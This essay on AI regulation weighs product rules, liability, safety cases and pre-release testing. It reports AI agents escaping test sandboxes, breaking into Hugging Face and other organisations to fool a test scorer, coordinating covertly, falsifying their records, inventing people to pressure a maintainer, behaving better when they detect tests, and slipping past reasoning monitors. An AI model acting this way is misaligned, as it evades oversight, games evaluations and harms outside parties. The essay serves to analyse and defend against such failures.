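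Ofria deleted the digital creatures that showed their speed during the test, so the fast ones that survived were those that showed it only outside the test. They had no intent to deceive, and nobody had programmed them to behave this way. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during tests, but engineers had written software to make them do so, and investigators could look for it. These examples are small and old, however, and they don't show how often tests of frontier models are misleading.

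Korzekwa argues that an AI system could cause damage before it is released. To do real work, a system has to make plans and use information about the wider world, and some things help with almost any plan. An agent running a long calculation, for example, will finish sooner with more computers and won't finish at all if someone switches it off. It might therefore seek computers it wasn't assigned, or try to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it either aim. It could copy itself or break into other systems if it has internet access, or it might persuade an employee to help if it doesn't.

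Such an escape may not take much intelligence. In November 1988 a simple program called the Morris worm spread within 24 hours to about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. Korzekwa adds that a system with unwanted aims has a reason to hide its attempts to escape, which makes them hard to detect.

The weakest step in the argument is from "more computers would help" to "the system will try to get them". Korzekwa admits that it is difficult to know whether a particular system will do this, and he claims only that there is good reason for caution. But approval is meant to give influence only to systems that have passed their tests, and it fails if a system gains influence that people haven't given it.

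Part of the objection would hold even if AI systems did not pursue goals. Acemoglu's Corporation X, for example, could become dangerous without selling anything. Product rules usually apply when a company offers something to customers, so a company that kept its best model for its own research or stock trading could escape most of them.

### How much of ordinary regulation does this rule out?

Korzekwa says he is not an expert on real product safety rules, and his description fits household goods such as kettles better than medicines. A drug company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, and an American power company needs a licence before it builds a nuclear reactor. Governments also regulate laboratories that study dangerous viruses, even those that sell nothing. His argument is therefore strong against rules that take effect only when a product is sold, but AI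 policy could still copy plenty of other existing regulation.

Korzekwa concludes that product rules are inadequate on their own, though the title of his post is harsher. He finds it plausible that a good overall policy will include rules like those for products, especially early on, while governments are still learning. Tegmark, who fears superintelligence, likewise wants to start with drug-style approval.

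In *AI Is Not A Product*, Anton Leicht argues that product regulation offers no way to decide how much benefit to give up for how much safety. Someone has to make that decision because the knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good chemistry tutor also make it a good guide for a poisoner, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Leicht argues that politicians will instead add a separate restriction for each group that complains.

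This is not true of all product regulation, because the FDA weighs benefits against harms when it approves a cancer drug with severe side effects. But it can do this for one disease at a time. For a general-purpose model, an official would have to compare better tutoring for millions of pupils with a slightly higher chance of a poisoning, and no existing agency is responsible for both.

### A harm too large to pay for

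Liability seems to avoid some of these problems, since it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model will do. If a developer has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to look for dangers itself, including those in its own laboratory. But liability provides this incentive only for harm up to the amount the developer can pay.

To use invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, a little under half of what the world produces in a year, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $50 trillion divided by 1,000, or $50 billion. A court could take at most $1 trillion from the developer, so the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion.

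Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would remove the risk completely. It would be worth buying for society, because $10 billion is much less than $50 billion. A company that looked only at its own expected losses would refuse, because the safeguard would save it only $1 billion. The same company would pay $10 billion to prevent a guaranteed loss of $20 billion, so liability can work well for moderate harms and fail for the largest.

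Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay damages "judgment-proof". The executives of such a company might still buy a safeguard because they don't want to live through a catastrophe or die in one. But the public's protection would then depend on their conscience or fear, and a rival who thought the risk was one in a million would not feel the same pressure.

### Making companies pay for near misses

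Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, tries to fix this weakness in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Tort law lets people sue for injuries. Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims.

Weil first proposes strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness when even experts don't know which precautions would have worked. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay even if he took reasonable care, because the law treats keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. He thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Strict liability would make a developer more likely to have to pay, but would not increase the amount it is able to pay.

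Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous abilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). If the developer in the example had to buy $2 trillion of cover, insurers would need to charge at least $2 billion to break even, so the developer would now face about $3 billion of the $50 billion expected cost. An insurer that could lose that much would also want to inspect the developer's safeguards. But insurers usually base prices on past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. No group of insurers could pay $50 trillion, either.

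The United States has faced this problem with nuclear power. A 1957 law limits how much the industry has to pay after an accident, currently to about $16 billion, and the government relies on licences and inspectors to keep reactors safe.

Weil proposes a way to deal with harms that are too large to insure. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had taken. The company would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had the means to pay.

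In the example, the developer bears $1 billion of a $50 billion expected cost, so punitive damages would have to cover the other $49 billion. If the model has a 50% chance of causing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, damages of $98 billion would be enough. With a 10% chance, they would have to be $490 billion, almost half of what the company is worth. With a 1% chance, they would have to be $4.9 trillion, and the company would again be unable to pay. Punitive damages therefore solve the problem only if small accidents are much more common than catastrophes and happen first.

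It also requires a judge or jury to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. The example assumed a probability of 1 in 1,000. In a real case, one expert might estimate 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million, and the resulting damages would differ by a factor of 10,000.

Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without doing much about large ones. For example, a developer could train its model to avoid minor thefts that people notice, without fixing whatever would make it attempt a major one. He would therefore allow punitive damages only if the most cost-effective ways to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This limit is sensible, but it gives the court another question to decide.

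American law currently restricts punitive damages too tightly to allow any of this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil calls his proposals "much more controversial" than his account of existing law. He says most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that any legislature would pass his plan.

Even people who worry about catastrophic AI risk disagree about how much liability can do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on people who have no say and get no compensation. He is right about the problem, and liability lets the people who know the model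 best choose the precautions. But it is a poor main defence against a disaster that comes without an earlier near miss.

### Oversight during training and internal use

In a May 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about two dozen colleagues called for outside auditors to have access to frontier models from the start of development, and for developers to have to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. For exceptionally capable models, they wanted governments to be ready to license development, halt it, and require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for foreign states.

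Some companies had already promised part of this voluntarily. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. The three policies compared in an earlier edition provided for tests during training as well as before release, and set conditions under which the developer would stop.

But these policies still mostly treated release as the dangerous moment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards for a system with "High" capability before deployment. Only a system with "Critical" capability, one that could create an entirely new route to severe harm, also needs them during development.

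By late 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems during a test, OpenAI was describing practices much closer to what Korzekwa wanted. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It says it relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how the model will behave.

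However, a company can drop its own rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked Congress to make such rules compulsory. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposal would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Other independent evaluators would work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees.

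Amodei would then make the company wait 60 to 90 days before it used a powerful new model to help develop the next one. This delay has no equivalent in product law. If a model with a hidden tendency to sabotage safety tests began work on its successor the day after its training ended, it could weaken the successor's tests before anyone had properly studied the first model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

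The last item would let officials stop a company from training or using a more capable model if its safeguards had not improved enough. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Consumer product rules rarely deal much with theft, because stealing a product such as a kettle does not make it more dangerous. But someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, however carefully a regulator checked them.

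These rules would apply in addition to liability. InfoCom reports that under Amodei's plan, a company that had followed every rule could still be sued, as American carmakers usually can.

Existing law covers a few of the risks from models that AI companies use internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with a California law and the EU's AI Act, applies mainly to models the company has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

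Outside evaluators are probably the most useful addition, because every other measure depends on accurate information about what happens inside the company. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, reported in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had strong reason to find these itself, since it had been reviewing its security for weeks.

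### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to make such an argument for building a system as well as for releasing it. Under many product rules, a maker shows that it ran a list of tests. With a safety case, the maker must explain why those tests are enough, and a reviewer looks for flaws in the argument.

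Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new coding agent for three months. It claims that the agent will not cause serious harm on the company's network during that time because the agent cannot reach the internet, a monitor will notice if it tries, and an engineer can stop it within a minute. To support the claim about the monitor, the developer cites an experiment in which colleagues staged 100 escape attempts and the monitor caught 97.

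A reviewer might ask whether a real attempt would look like the staged ones, or whether the agent could tell which were staged. If the developer has no good answer, the claim about the monitor fails, and it is clear that safety now depends on the other two. This is the main advantage over a list of tests, because Ofria could have passed his own inspection for months without noticing that it relied on a false assumption.

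Developers can also argue that a model cannot do the harm. This is the easiest argument to test, but it stops working as models improve. The hardest argument is that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to.

A safety case remains useful after release. The AI Security Institute gives the example of a response team that goes back to the original case when a new problem appears, to decide whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. But the institute does not think anyone can yet write a full case for the most capable systems. It has been working on "sketches", which outline the arguments and evidence that a particular safety method would need.

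In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

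The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the company's interim suggestions. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, measure how often it recognises that it is being tested, and stop if that figure gets too high. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and have a monitor that automatically pauses a run when it detects something dangerous. These precautions are sensible, but a safety case would also have to show that the remaining risk is small enough, and the guidelines do not cover internal use or release.

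Even in aviation, a safety case can be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturer's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the danger. The people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as a formality. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could easily make the same mistakes.

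### Can anyone meet this burden of proof?

Critics reply that developers may be unable to prove their systems are safe. Korzekwa himself writes that nobody knows how to verify the safety of highly capable systems and that this may remain true for the foreseeable future. If so, a law requiring such proof would in effect ban these systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI does not call for drastic policies, see no need to risk banning a useful technology.

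Some supporters would accept a ban. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed one with Senator Bernie Sanders, said after Amodei's essay that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". But most proposals for safety cases require less than proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The context matters because a developer may be able to show that a model is safe enough to run for a week on a sealed network, even if it cannot show that the model is safe for anyone to download.

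Kasirzadeh thinks it is ahistorical to treat AI as an exception among dangerous technologies, and recommends borrowing from aircraft certification and the monitoring of medicines. Safety researchers also borrow from other industries, which is where they got the safety case. They and Kasirzadeh disagree mainly about how well the old methods transfer. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights what it will do when an operator gives it access to a bank, whereas an engineer can calculate from physics how hot a reactor's fuel will get if a pump fails.

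The other common reply is that such rules favour the largest companies. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says that regulation only frontier developers can afford would let them write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

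Thresholds that exempt small companies address most of the complaint about cost, as they do for drug-style approval. The complaint about officials is stronger. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June showed why a law would need to state what evidence a developer must provide and let the developer appeal to a court.

Rules that slow down development also put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have to follow them. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and half of the lead over Chinese developers. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, but the company would still lose ground to rivals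 that didn't wait. Amodei proposes applying the wait to every American developer by law and tightening controls on chip exports to China.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposal, supports a rule that developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability. Two of the companies that would bear this burden of proof are therefore asking for some version of it, which makes it harder to argue that no developer could meet it. Their support is also a good reason to have someone else decide which safeguards are sufficient.

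## Does danger begin at release, and can tests rule it out?

Korzekwa doubted that inspection would work or come in time, but his examples were mostly small and old. The evidence is better now, partly because AI models broke into other organisations' computers during tests in 2026.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a drug company gives a new pill to 3,000 patients and none of them suffers liver failure. The pill may still cause liver failure, but too rarely to have appeared in the trial. If each patient has the same independent risk p, the chance that one patient avoids liver failure is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%. A higher risk would make a trial with no cases even less likely, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

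Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

A trial of 3,000 patients is often enough for a drug, because side effects too rare to show up in the trial hurt people one at a time, and doctors can report them after approval. A test of that size is less reassuring for a product that people use constantly. If people hold 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in 1,000 goes dangerously wrong, that is 100,000 dangerous conversations a day. A developer who ran 3,000 tests without a failure could not rule out a rate slightly below one in 1,000.

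Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no deadlier than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

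AI developers can do some tests much faster, since a model can answer 3 million short questions in very little time. Testing agents takes longer. Anthropic reports that the runs in which its models broke into real companies lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Three million ten-hour runs would take 125 days, even with 10,000 agents working at once.

Someone would then have to find out what the agents had done. Researchers used about $400,000 worth of computing to examine about 1,300 long agent runs in August 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At that price, examining 3 million runs would cost more than $900 million, although searching for one known kind of failure would be far cheaper.

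To show that a product has a very low failure rate, engineers usually combine parts that fail separately and test each part, rather than testing the whole product. If a car's main brakes fail once in 1,000 emergencies and its backup brakes also fail once in 1,000, both will fail together about once in a million, and a few thousand tests of each are enough to support that figure. But this works only if the failures are independent. If the same frozen fluid disables both sets of brakes, the backup adds nothing and the chance of both failing is 1 in 1,000.

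### Failures that come together

AI developers also combine safeguards, such as training a model to behave well, keeping it on a closed network, and monitoring its actions with a second model. Anthropic found a case in which two of these layers would have failed for the same reason. Its model Mythos 5 attacked real computers while writing in its reasoning that they were part of a simulation. When Anthropic later ran new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the record, they missed the attack because they also accepted this claim. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught it.

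Repeating a test can also add no new information. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 test situations and runs each one 1,000 times. If the model fails only in certain kinds of situation, and always fails in those, every repeat gives the same result as the first run. The million runs then count as only 1,000 trials, which can rule out failures more common than about 1 in 333. With a million independent trials, the developer could rule out failures more common than about 1 in 333,000.

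Developers usually add some randomness to a model's output, so two copies can respond differently to the same situation. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When researchers reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. Repeating a test is therefore worthwhile, but it cannot replace testing in a wider range of situations.

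Copies of a model can also influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, after finding a way to exchange messages during a hacking test. METR found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on their shared message board quickly joined in. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one model.

That 90% doesn't mean that the model attacks other companies nine times out of ten. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the message board. But it shows how badly the rule of three could mislead. The rule assumes independent trials. One patient's reaction to a pill doesn't make the next 500 patients react, but agents can influence one another. If OpenAI had tested this model one copy at a time, it might have collected thousands of clean results without learning how a group would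 behave.

### When a model recognises the test

Trials must also resemble real use. Drug trials fall short when they leave out pregnant women or very old people, but a drug's effect on a patient's liver does not depend on whether a researcher is watching. A language model may behave better during a test if the text contains signs that it is a test, such as an email from a company with an implausible name.

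In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

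However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it treated the situation as a test and more common if it treated the situation as real. The training may well have helped, but some of the improvement could have come from models recognising tests, and these figures don't show how often the models would act covertly in ordinary use.

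The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, finds that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. It also warns that test results do not reliably predict what a system will do in practice. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported that every frontier model it tested for cheating did cheat, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

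In 2026, Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated the real world as a test. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic then reran the model with edited evidence to find out whether the supposed simulation explained its behaviour. When the surroundings looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the preceding task, were much more likely to read it as real.

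Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. This bias makes ordinary test results hard to interpret. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their surroundings were simulated. They might be harmless outside a simulation, or they might find reasons to call the real world a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

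One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a "realism win rate", which measures how well test conversations pass for real ones. It also describes an attempt to improve that rate by giving the testing program resources from real deployments. Testers can also connect a model to the live internet, which makes the test very realistic, but then anything the model does wrong may hurt someone outside the laboratory.

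### What tests can still catch

Testing is still useful, because a single failure shows that a model can fail, even though it takes thousands of successes to show that failure is rare. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing ordinary software can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A model's ability to recognise tests also matters less when it fails one, since a developer has good reason not to release a model that misbehaves even when it may be under observation.

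In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). This is how approval before sale should work. Testing revealed a fault, and the company held back a product that would have earned a lot of money. But no regulator required the test or could have enforced the result, and a decision not to sell a model does not by itself stop the company's own staff from using it.

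Tests also help developers compare models. The drop from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation is useful even if neither number predicts behaviour outside the simulation. Similarly, a crash test can show that one car protects its driver better than another without predicting how many drivers will die.

The main weakness of tests is that they can reveal only the kinds of failure they give a model a chance to commit. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The auditing had never included a hacking exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. In separate work on automating safety research, Anthropic notes that some failures may be so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them.

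### The attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence that a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a network that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

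On 8 July, agents got past the network's controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its live data-processing servers, took login details and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. It says its customers' data was not affected.

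Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly to get clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

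Many of the agents had impossible tasks. In OpenAI's experience, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

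METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigators would study and could remove confidential information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without telling readers. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. But the basic facts do not depend on that analysis, because Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently.

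OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and some had reached the internet by the end of that month. On 27 June a security alarm led staff to a hacking test that was using the company's systems in ways nobody had intended, but they decided not to stop it. After a second alarm on 5 July, they shut down the affected system and fixed the flaws they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

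### Break-ins at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that a model had broken into a real organisation in six of them. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so there were three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them.

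In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional company in an exercise. It obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a harmful program in a public software library. The program was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose login details the model then used. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's web application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

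Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the bad runs had been scattered at random, a check of 3,000 runs would have had about an 88% chance of missing them all. But each incident came from a particular exercise, so someone checking only other exercises would have found nothing, however many runs she read. The review itself missed some relevant records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

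The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not known of the break-in either. Greg Casar, the congressman who has proposed banning AI too powerful to control, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. According to a copy of the letter from his office, nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested that it would have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure.

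AISI had its own incident in the same month. Its staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found that agents had gone beyond the exercise in 10 runs, taking 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people or organisations. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

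Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs, but by the rule of three, that rules out only a rate above about 7%, even if all five were equally likely to misbehave.

Mythos 5's rate is thousands of times higher than the overall rate in Anthropic's review, but the two rates measure different things. AISI counted attempts as well as break-ins and gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic counted only break-ins, by many models, mostly in tests without internet access. A drug's rate of side effects also varies between groups of patients, but rarely by this much. A certificate giving one failure rate for Mythos 5 would mean very little unless it also described the test conditions.

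According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe of Hugging Face, which reported the attack before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, or of AISI, which has no model to sell. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has counted 44 cases in which agents from large developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. These were therefore not isolated events, but it is unclear how common they are because nobody knows how many similar runs went well.

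### Dangerous models or careless laboratories?

A safety researcher can argue that these incidents disprove the assumption that danger begins with sale. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was not for sale and was never going to be, so a regulator with the power to block releases would have had no release to block. Anthropic also has an internal model that it does not plan to sell, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In several of the incidents, the harm came from the pre-release tests that product safety relies on.

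People who see AI as a normal technology can reply that every incident involved an ordinary mistake. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and a shared system they could communicate through, then did not act on its alarms. Anthropic and the contractor that built its exercises had misunderstood each other about internet access. AISI deliberately switched the access on, did not tell the agents what was off limits, and had no system for watching them as they worked. The models also lacked protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI found in early experiments that its coding product's normal instructions and controls cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

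Virus laboratories offer one model for preventing such mistakes. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox, which she had almost certainly caught from a laboratory on the floor below. In response, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over, until only two laboratories in the world officially kept any. Rules for AI laboratories could require sealed networks, live monitoring, a duty to stop when an alarm sounds, and outside inspections.

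The two explanations are compatible, since in both, the harm came before sale. The dispute is over whether good containment would be enough as models improve. An AI agent is harder to contain than a virus, partly because it can search for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's agents found and used software flaws that nobody had known about. An agent can also tamper with the records that laboratory inspectors rely on. METR found that in about 7% of the runs it studied, agents had falsified small parts of their own records to experiment with fooling the scorer.

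In July, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After a longer study, it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still thinks a properly closed network would have prevented the break-ins. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their exercises, so it is debatable whether they had begun to act for themselves, which is part of Acemoglu's definition of T. Both companies paused some training of unreleased models (Nolan, 2026), which suggests that they did not think the problem was limited to a few badly configured tests.

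The case for relying on laboratory rules would be stronger if outsiders confirmed that the test networks were sealed and more capable models then stayed inside them for several years. The case is somewhat weaker because METR and Redwood found new weaknesses at OpenAI in October, after weeks of internal review. It would also be stronger if clear instructions proved to be enough. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

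The case would be weaker if models kept attacking targets despite having clear evidence that those targets were real and off limits, or if training kept producing this behaviour. The evidence on training is mixed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe and exploit computer systems became more common during one of its research model's training runs, and had sometimes earned a reward. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training records, but such reasoning did not increase during training, and the company's newer models show less of it.

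METR could not test these possibilities on OpenAI's research model, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the attack. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not give the model clearer instructions and see whether it would still attack. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

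## Can society learn from AI accidents in time?

The break-ins of 2026 did limited damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic changed how they test models afterwards. Most technologies have become safer in this way, with investigators finding the cause of an accident and engineers or lawmakers fixing it. Early X-ray operators worked without shielding, and many lost fingers or hands to radiation before hospitals protected their staff. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals. The method works because an accident can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, but it requires someone to be hurt first.

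As life became safer over the twentieth century, new risks stood out more and people came to expect more precautions in advance. Companies have tested self-driving cars far more thoroughly than anyone tested the first cars, and AI developers look for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Still, they do not foresee everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the harm from AI companions and flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise. The AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened when the guide was written in September 2025.

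### Forty years, nine months and five weeks

Millions of Americans owned cars by the 1920s, but Congress did not provide for federal safety standards until 1966. Road crashes had killed a million Americans by the end of 1951. Since each crash killed only a few people, no single crash forced Congress to act.

Drug law changed much faster. The poisonous medicine of 1937 killed people in September and October, and President Roosevelt signed the new drug law the following June. The deaths came close together and had an obvious cause, and Congress had already been debating a reform bill since 1933. Similarly, the 1962 law came less than a year after doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects, but Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. In both cases, the accident led Congress to pass a law that people had spent years preparing. An AI bill that fails in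 one Congress may therefore still be useful if an accident happens during the next.

A regulator that already has the necessary powers can move faster still. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading seems to have played a part. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission approved circuit breakers that pause trading in a share whose price moves too sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite this as an example of how governments can regulate dangerous new uses of AI as they arise. Software companies can act even faster on their own products, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days.

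### Two conditions

For society to learn from accidents, the first serious ones must be survivable, and people must correct the problem faster than the danger grows. Cars met both conditions. A car built in 1966 was faster than one built in 1926, but a crash still killed only a few people. Many people died because safety improvements came late, but the delay did not turn any single crash into a catastrophe.

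The second condition depends on how fast the worst possible accident grows and how long people take to respond. Suppose the worst accident a technology could cause doubles in size every d months, and people need L months after the first accident to put an effective remedy in place. By then, the worst possible accident is 2^(L/d) times as large as it was when the first accident happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first accident kills 10 people and that the number the worst accident could kill doubles every year. If a law takes nine months to pass, like the drug law of 1938, the worst accident could kill about 17 people by then. If it takes three years, about as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act, the worst accident could kill 80. If the number doubles every four months instead, it reaches about 48 after nine months and more than 5,000 after three years.

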